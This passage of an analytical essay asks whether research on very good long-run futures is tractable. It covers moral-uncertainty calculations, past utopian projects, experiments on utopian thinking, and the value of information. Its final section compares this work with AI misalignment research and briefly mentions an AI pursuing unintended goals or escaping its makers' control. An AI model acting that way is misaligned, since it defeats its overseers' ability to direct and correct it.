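If we give each view equal weight and average the numbers, the common-sense utopia is worth about 0.53, so it counts as mostly-great. A cautious policy might have a 90 per cent chance of leading to the common-sense utopia, with the remaining 10 per cent split equally between the best feasible future and extinction. An ambitious policy might have a 70 per cent chance of leading to the best feasible future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future. The cautious policy scores 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, far worse than extinction.

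However, the averages depend on the assumption that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. We could instead assume that suffering is equally bad on the view with no limits and the view with only an upper limit. To make their worst futures equally bad, we multiply every number in the "No limits" column by 10,000. The ambitious policy then comes out far ahead, scoring about 1,667 compared with about 168 for the cautious one.

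Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the assumption of equal stakes. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within our reach was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. The assumption of equal stakes implies that this discovery should have made someone give the unlimited view less than a billionth of its former influence over choices with known effects, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible methods give unlimited views more influence over choices among good futures, which makes the overall judgement fussier. But when they tried a statistical method that gives each view roughly equal influence, the two policies came out nearly equal. They draw only tentative conclusions, which seems right, since nobody can test a method of comparing moral theories by observing how the future goes.

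### What would show how large the target is

Some of the uncertainty is about facts. If people can't settle other star systems, the best feasible future is much smaller than Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose, and a good civilisation around the Sun might come much closer to it. If settlement is safe and takes few resources, fewer possible futures would come close to the best, at least for anyone who thinks value has no limit. If digital minds can't have experiences, societies can't go wrong by mistreating them, although they could still waste resources by creating them in the belief that they have good lives. Brain research might also show whether experiences far better than today's best are possible, and whether they require very unusual conditions.

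Evidence from history could show whether societies tend to get several things right together. Researchers might examine whether countries that abolished slavery early also gave women the vote early, and whether the link remains after allowing for wealth and pressure from other countries. If moral improvements usually came together because people had become better at recognising mistakes, the factors in the product model would not be independent, and good futures would be less rare than the model suggests. If countries often corrected one wrong while committing another, good futures would look rarer.

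Surveys could test whether people's values multiply. Respondents might compare a future that lacks freedom with one that lacks both freedom and friendship, and say what risk of extinction they would accept to restore what is missing. If value is the product of the scores, doubling the score for freedom doubles the value of any future. If value is the average, doubling that score adds the same amount however good the rest of the future is. Respondents would have to consider gambles as well as rank futures, because the product and its fifth root give the same ranking. People are bad at judging small probabilities, though, and what they value may differ from what is valuable.

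Philosophers could also look for an easygoing view that avoids sudden jumps in value and doesn't favour extinction. Finding one would remove two of Moorhouse and MacAskill's main objections. A proof that no such view is possible would strengthen their case, though people could still decide that one of those flaws is easier to accept than risking a common-sense utopia for a tiny chance of something better.

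## Whether past attempts show the project to be intractable

Writers, planners and founders of communities have worked on good futures for centuries, so anyone who proposes more of this work should be able to say what came of the earlier efforts. Skoglund and Erkers think people haven't tried enough to conclude that the subject is intractable. But they also list the objection that attempts to build utopias have a bad record, including failed communes, badly planned cities and violent purges.

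Past attempts at utopia mainly show that putting one into practice is difficult and dangerous. A failed attempt is evidence about whether people can form an accurate idea of a good future only if a mistaken idea caused the failure. Even then, the attempt may have helped if somebody learned from the mistake.

### What builders and planners left behind

In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared thirty American communes that began between 1780 and 1860. Only nine lasted for twenty-five years. Those nine had more often than the others asked their members to make sacrifices, such as handing over their property or giving up alcohol. Kanter answered a definite question, but survival is a poor measure of how good a community is, since the Shakers, who forbade sex, outlasted almost all the others.

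We can learn more from the Israeli kibbutzim, which began by sharing income equally. Many founders hoped that children raised in them wouldn't mind earning less than they could elsewhere. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that the most skilled members were the most likely to leave. When many kibbutzim introduced unequal pay, the richer ones, whose members had more to lose by leaving, stayed closer to full equality. Anyone who designs an equal society now has to explain why its most productive members would stay.

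Otto Neurath, a Viennese philosopher and economist, wanted to make this sort of learning systematic. *Otto Neurath's Scientific Utopianism Revisited* (Linsbichler and Ferreira da Cunha, 2023) describes his more than century-old plan for social scientists to design many possible societies and compare them, much as engineers compare designs for a machine. They would work out how each change would affect the rest of the society. For example, a new health centre improves a town only if people can travel to it, have decent sanitation and know what the doctors can treat.

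Linsbichler and Ferreira da Cunha treat utopias as parts of thought experiments that expose inconsistent beliefs. Suppose someone believes that a society is good if its members get what they want, and accepts that engineers could one day design people who want only to serve others. Her theory implies that a society full of contented servants would be good, but she is sure that it wouldn't be. She must give up the theory, her judgment of that society, the assumption that such people are possible, or the claim that the theory has this implication. The thought experiment doesn't settle which, so two people could discover the same inconsistency and resolve it in opposite ways.

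Neurath's own utopia faced a tougher test. In 1919 he ran a Munich office meant to socialise the Bavarian economy, and he wanted planners to calculate in physical quantities instead of money. The economist Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that without market prices, planners couldn't tell whether a railway was worth the steel and labour it would use. Socialist economists later answered that planners could adjust official prices until shortages disappeared. Friedrich Hayek objected that no office could collect the scattered knowledge that market prices reflect. The debate didn't settle what a good society is, but few economists now defend an economy without money. Criticism gave people a reason to drop one picture of the good future, which is one mark of a workable programme.

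Linsbichler and Ferreira da Cunha think social science is still far from the comparative study of utopias that Neurath wanted, which supports the claim that too little has been done. A sceptic could answer that if the idea has attracted so few researchers in a hundred years, it is probably harder to carry out than it sounds.

### Utopian studies and real utopias

Scholars did take up utopias in other ways. North American researchers founded a Society for Utopian Studies in 1975, and Lyman Tower Sargent compiled a bibliography of thousands of utopian works in English. Much of the field interprets texts. Scholars can answer why More included slaves in *Utopia*, but even a good answer wouldn't show us how to choose between two futures.

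The British sociologist Ruth Levitas wanted the field to do more, and in *Utopia as Method* (2013) she revived H. G. Wells's proposal that sociologists create utopias and criticise them exhaustively. Her method has three parts. The first, which she calls "archaeological", is to identify the picture of a good society implicit in a political programme. For example, a government that judges every policy by whether it gets people into jobs assumes that nearly everyone in a good society has paid work, and may overlook people who care for relatives. The second, "architectural" part is to design alternative institutions. The third, "ontological" part is to ask what kind of people would live under them and whether we should want to become like them.

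Levitas's method is good at finding errors of omission. It makes people state ideals they had left unspoken and consider Paul's question about changed preferences from the start when they design a society. But Levitas thinks every utopia should remain provisional and open to argument, and she offers no procedure for deciding when an argument has succeeded, so two people could use the method carefully, produce different utopias, and each keep their own.

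The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright came closer to such a procedure. He began his Real Utopias Project in 1991 and set out its results in *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010). He looked for institutions that already embody some of what people hope for, including Wikipedia, worker-owned firms and city budgets that residents help to write. He then put proposals to three tests. A proposal is desirable if it would serve the right values. It is viable if, once in place, it would keep producing the benefits its supporters expect without destroying itself. It is achievable if people could get there from where they are now.

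Wright spent most of his effort on viability, or how proposed institutions would behave if people adopted them. Researchers can often study this with ordinary social science. It is more concrete than a list of desirable principles, and easier to study than whether people can achieve a change decades from now, which depends on political events nobody can foresee.

Participatory budgeting is his best example. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre began letting residents set spending priorities in 1989, and other cities copied it. The economist Sónia Gonçalves found in 2014 that Brazilian municipalities using the system put more of their budgets into health and sanitation, and that infant mortality fell. A mayor could act on that result. But Porto Alegre itself weakened the process after the party that introduced it lost power, which shows that even an institution that works well can be fragile.

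Wright's project satisfies all four marks to some extent, but it succeeds most with institutions that people can try in one city within a few years. The evidence quickly gets weaker for larger and longer changes, as basic income shows. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, and they reported higher life satisfaction than a comparison group and worked slightly more. A two-year trial with 2,000 people can't show how work and family life would change if everyone expected the money for life, let alone what a society would be like after five centuries of basic income.

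### Futures studies and "future making"

Specialists in futures studies have tried to look further ahead since the middle of the twentieth century. They commonly distinguish possible, probable and preferable futures. In 1982 the Canadian researcher John Robinson named a method for studying preferable futures "backcasting", in which planners describe a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. More than forty years later, MacAskill recommended the same procedure for the world after AGI. Some approaches that look untried may therefore already have been tried in work that newcomers haven't read.

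Governments and companies have used these methods widely, but usually to plan a few decades ahead, toward a goal that was already set. An energy planner may start from a country that burns no fossil fuels and work out how to reach it. People can notice if her plan fails, for example because solar panels cost more than she assumed. But even a successful plan wouldn't show whether that country would be a good place to live.

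Management researchers have recently argued about whether they should study desirable futures at all. In the Journal of Management Studies, *A bright future for future-making research* gives Comi and her colleagues' side of a debate published in 2025. "Future making" means working out what may happen and then negotiating and shaping what people would prefer. Comi and her colleagues want researchers to help people create desirable futures through a democratic process that includes marginalised groups. Wenzel, Cabantous and Koch want to study all the practices by which people deal with the future, whatever their aims. Wright (not Erik Olin Wright) thinks future-making researchers ignore decades of research on scenario planning.

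Wickert, who edited the debate, identified the main disagreement as whether such research should be free of values or driven by them. Comi and her colleagues hope that people with different values can agree on a plan without agreeing on everything else. That is a sensible aim, and researchers could test it by checking whether the participating groups still supported the plan five years later. So far, though, the researchers in the debate are arguing about what their field is for. Such disputes are normal in a young field, but this one is discouraging because the subject is seventy years old.

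Utrecht University's *Visioning and societal transformation* (2025), a set of guidelines for people who run exercises in imagining the future, disputes a premise that Skoglund and Erkers rely on. It says there is no shortage of imagination about the future, and that visions which challenge present society exist but rarely influence decisions. If so, producing more visions would do little good. The useful question would be why politicians and companies ignore the existing ones, which political scientists are better equipped to answer than philosophers.

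### Experiments on utopian thinking

According to the same guidelines, people who encounter a really different future have a good chance of being inspired to act. Skoglund and Erkers similarly suggest that attractive accounts could draw people into long-term work. Psychologists have tested a version of this claim.

Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018), in *Functions of Utopia*, examined Levitas's earlier suggestion that utopias can make people criticise their society, try to change it, or escape into fantasy. They first questioned 341 people in the United States and Britain. Those who often thought about ideal societies were more willing to work for change, but also found daydreams about imagined worlds more appealing. The researchers then ran an experiment with 201 Americans, in which three groups wrote for a few minutes about their own ideal society and a control group went straight to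 the questions. The table gives average scores.

| Measure | Wrote about a utopia | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to act for social change | 4.76 | 4.34 |
| Satisfaction with society | 2.61 | 3.18 |
| Belief that the present system is fair | 3.15 | 3.75 |
| Wish to escape into fantasy | 4.34 | 4.24 |

Only the difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. The effect on willingness to act was modest. A randomly chosen writer would score higher than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 60 per cent of the time.

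In another experiment, with 197 people, those who described an ideal society, either alone or before describing the present one, became more willing to act than those who wrote only about present life. People who described the present first and the ideal second did not. Fernando and colleagues suggest that an ideal motivates people when they use it as a standard for judging the society they have.

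Later results were weaker. *What could be?* (Lizzio-Wilson, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) draws on four experiments about economic inequality, climate change and gun laws, with 1,078 participants in total. Asking people to imagine a future in which the problem had been solved had few significant effects. The paper also cites two studies of climate action. In one, imagining a better future made supporters of climate justice less exhausted but no more active. In the other, it increased hope and reduced fear, which seem to have worked against each other. The four experiments didn't exactly repeat the 2018 work, since participants imagined the end of a single problem and most already supported the cause. Still, the results are a reason to expect less from a few minutes of utopian thinking as a way to recruit activists.

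Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues then looked only at the 509 people who had done the imagining. They had predicted that some would write mainly to criticise, some to plan change and some to escape. They found the planners, who made up 72 per cent, but not the other two groups. Instead, 22 per cent described rather neutral futures and 6 per cent described bad ones, although the instructions had asked for an ideal. The planners were the most willing to act, but this doesn't show that their visions motivated them, because people who are already committed may imagine better futures. When the researchers analysed the wording of the descriptions, four of their six predictions failed and two succeeded only in part.

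The content of a vision may matter too. In *Greens or Space Invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues compared an ecological utopia with a high-technology one. According to Fernando's summary in *Project Earthrise*, the proceedings of a conference on planetary health, writing about the green utopia made people keener to change society, but writing about the technological one did not. For *Visioning Sustainable Futures*, Bosone, Thiriot and colleagues ran an experiment with 300 people. Positive visions of a low-carbon future raised participants' intentions to act, whichever aspect of that future the vision emphasised.

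Psychologists have therefore found answerable questions and a way to notice errors, and they publish their failed predictions. A campaign group deciding whether to pay for a hopeful film could use the results, although the experiments measured only what people said they intended to do, usually minutes later. But a vision's power to motivate people is not evidence that the future it describes would be good. *Utopianism and Politics* (Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) combined seven datasets on 1,413 Americans and Australians. In the United States, people at both ends of the political spectrum thought about ideal societies slightly more than people in the centre. If the two ends have opposite ideals in mind, encouraging everyone to imagine utopia could make them disagree more.

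### What failure would prove

None of these traditions has produced an account of a very good long-run future that most informed people accept. How strongly this suggests that the project is intractable depends on how likely past work was to succeed if the project was tractable.

Suppose that 50 of 100 equally promising fields are tractable, and that the work done so far had a 10 per cent chance of success in each tractable field and no chance in the others. Five fields will have succeeded, and 45 of the remaining 95 will be tractable. A field that hasn't succeeded therefore still has a 47 per cent chance of being tractable, only slightly below the original 50 per cent. But if the work had a 90 per cent chance of success in each tractable field, only 5 of the 55 fields without success would be tractable, or 9 per cent.

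| Belief before looking at the record | Belief after failure, if success had a 10% chance | If success had a 50% chance | If success had a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 78% | 67% | 29% |

Two people who both start with a 50 per cent probability that the project is tractable, and who know the same history, can therefore reach very different conclusions if they disagree about how much of the past effort was relevant. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of relevant work by one researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success in a tractable field, and that scholars have spent a total of 5,000 years on utopias and desirable futures. In a tractable field, the chance that this work would have succeeded is about 10 per cent if 2 per cent of it was relevant, and about 90 per cent if 46 per cent was.

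The lower share seems more accurate for the question Skoglund and Erkers ask. Most of the work involved interpreting texts, planning for the next few decades, designing institutions for the present or measuring the effects of imagining. Hardly any of it compared the value of futures centuries away. Karnofsky's survey and the worldbuilding contest were recent and small, and the attempts to compare trajectories or estimate how rare very good futures are have mostly appeared since 2020.

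Failed attempts are also weaker evidence of intractability when they are similar. If a field is tractable and each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If all ten failed, confidence that the field is tractable would fall from 50 to about 10 per cent. But if all ten used the same method, which either works or doesn't, they would amount to a single attempt, and confidence would fall only to 44 per cent. Thousands of utopian novels each present one author's ideal as a finished society, so they are closer to attempts that share a method.

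However, it is suspiciously easy to defend a project by calling every earlier failure irrelevant. If Plato, Wells, Neurath and Levitas don't count, a critic may wonder whether any attempt would. People who make this defence should say what a relevant attempt would look like before they know whether it succeeds. They should also consider why so few people have made one. If capable scholars repeatedly approached the long-run question and moved on to something narrower, their choices are some evidence that they found it unmanageable, though they may also have moved on because universities and governments rarely pay for work on the year 3000.

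In the calculation, the record counts as plain failure, which is too harsh, because Wright's project and the study of kibbutzim added to knowledge about institutions. Suppose a mixed record like this one had a 50 per cent chance of appearing if the project was tractable and a 20 per cent chance if it wasn't. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that the project was tractable should then become 71 per cent confident. A sceptic could reply that social scientists would have learned as much about pay and city budgets even if the far future were impossible to study. The mixed record would then be equally likely either way and shouldn't change anyone's confidence. The reply is fair for the long run as a whole, but not for narrower questions, such as which institutions tend to correct their own mistakes.

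### When an untried idea deserves a try

The claim that too little has been tried shows, at most, that the record of past attempts shouldn't lower our estimate of how tractable the project is. It doesn't establish what that estimate should have been to begin with, and a lack of attempts is not in itself a reason to start a project. The claim also doesn't answer an objection in principle, such as Arrhenius's theorem.

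The philosopher of science Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that scientists accept a theory because of what it has achieved, but may reasonably work on a less successful one if it has recently led to solutions faster than its rivals. Recent work on long-run value does quite well by this standard. In a few years, researchers have distinguished advancing progress from improving its final level, and shown that the rarity of very good futures depends partly on whether different kinds of value multiply together. But these are early gains in a field with few critics, and researchers usually solve the easier problems first.

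The American philosopher C. S. Peirce thought that the resources a test requires should matter as much as the chance that the idea is true. An unlikely hypothesis can be worth testing first if the test takes only an afternoon. This reasoning supports small projects, such as a randomised comparison of two descriptions of the same society, but it doesn't support a large institute.

In the 1990s Philip Kitcher added that a group of researchers can do better by dividing its effort among different approaches than by having everyone follow the most promising one. Suppose 100 people using the favoured method would have a 60 per cent chance of solving a problem, and 95 people would have a 59 per cent chance. If the other five have a 10 per cent chance with an independent method, the group's total chance is about 63 per cent. The group gains from the five even though their method will probably fail.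 The same reasoning supports a small effort on very positive futures alongside a much larger one on existential risk, as long as the small effort has a real chance of finding something the larger one would miss.

Funders who have a standard for starting this research also need one for stopping it. Imre Lakatos called a research programme degenerating if its supporters only patch it to cope with bad results, and progressive if it leads to new discoveries. Paul Feyerabend objected that a degenerating programme might always recover, so no one can use this distinction to decide when to quit. A funder can avoid this problem by setting a date. It might pay for five years of work and renew the grant only if researchers have abandoned, for stated reasons, at least one account of a good future, and if at least one organisation has changed what it does because of their results.

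### What it would be worth to know

Skoglund and Erkers argue that finding out more is very valuable because the potential value of the work is high and very uncertain. But information is valuable only if someone can get it and it might lead them to choose differently.

Suppose a foundation can spend its budget either on reducing the risk of pandemics, which would do 100 units of good, or on improving the long-run future. It thinks the long-run work has a 30 per cent chance of being tractable and doing 300 units of good, and would otherwise achieve nothing. The expected value of the long-run work is 90 units, so the foundation chooses pandemics. If it could first find out for certain whether the long-run work is tractable, it would fund that work if it is and pandemics if it isn't, which raises the expected value to 160 units. Finding out would therefore be worth 60 units.

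No study will provide certainty. If a pilot project gives the right verdict 60 per cent of the time, whatever the truth is, the foundation can expect 108 units by following it, so the pilot is worth 8 units instead of 60. A pilot that is right half the time is worth nothing. Poor feedback therefore greatly weakens the argument, because the less reliable the feedback is, the less a funder should pay for it, however much is at stake. Skoglund and Erkers admit that they don't know how to get more information.

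The foundation could still choose questions with better feedback. It could learn fairly soon whether people's answers about gambles fit a model in which values multiply, or whether a citizens' assembly still considers an issue from all sides when lobbyists take an interest.

MacAskill also defends the work partly as a way to find out how tractable it is. In *Introducing Better Futures* he calls doubts about tractability the strongest argument against his view, and because of them he won't say that Flourishing deserves higher priority than Surviving. He thinks people should at least try to find out, and that better estimates of the two quantities would be very valuable for setting priorities. In *How to make the future better* he writes that the case "stands or falls" with how compelling the available actions are. He expects many of the actions he lists to turn out misguided or even harmful,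 and often recommends further research as the next step.

This is candid, but it leaves the case unproven by his own test. It is also risky, because researchers can recommend "more research" forever. His proposals would be easier to judge if he said what result would lead him to drop each one.

### The comparison with AI misalignment

MacAskill has a historical reason for optimism. In 2012 and 2013 he took part in seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which dealt largely with misalignment, the danger that an AI will pursue goals its makers didn't intend. He told 80,000 Hours in March 2025 that he had found the seminars frustrating and expected them to have little effect. He now thinks he was wrong, because the ideas have become so influential that most people who use them don't know where they came from. He hopes the same will happen in other neglected areas of preparation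 for AGI.

The example does show that a capable philosopher can badly underestimate early work on a strange subject. MacAskill's first impression resembled the one many people have of research on very good futures, so their impression deserves less weight than it might seem to.

But he picked the case because it succeeded. If nineteen equally speculative projects had begun in the same years and disappeared, he could still tell the same story. Neurath's comparative study of utopias also had an able founder, a new method and an apparently urgent subject. A century later, it has hardly begun. To learn much from such stories, someone would have to list speculative programmes before checking how they turned out, then count the successes.

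Influential work can also fail to solve the problem it addresses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did much of the earliest technical work on misalignment, announced at the end of 2020 that its main recent line of research had largely failed. Other researchers made more progress once they had capable AI systems to study. They could train a model, change the conditions and see whether it still followed instructions. Some questions about good futures may become easier in the same way. If people start making contracts with AIs, for instance, economists will be able to observe which contracts both sides keep. Researchers will never be able to run experiments on other questions, such as the total value of the next million years.

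People who worked on misalignment had a further advantage. Almost everyone prefers an AI that does what its makers intend to one that escapes their control, so they could recognise a failure even if they disagreed about nearly everything else. Ana and Ben can't agree on whether a civilisation of digital minds would be a failure, because one of them considers it a triumph and the other a disaster. MacAskill himself told 80,000 Hours that when he considers a good society of humans and trillions of AIs, "I have no clue what that good society looks like."

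The comparison works best for problems where we can recognise failure and will soon have something to observe, such as a small group using AI to seize power. MacAskill's work on preparing for AGI also focuses mainly on such problems. The comparison works much less well for describing a very good future, so success with such problems would tell us little about whether we can describe one.

Some of the people who took early writing about superintelligence most seriously later founded companies that build advanced AI, and critics blame those companies for speeding up a dangerous race. Skoglund and Erkers list a similar risk for their own proposal, since enthusiasm for a wonderful future could lead people to develop AI faster without making it safe.
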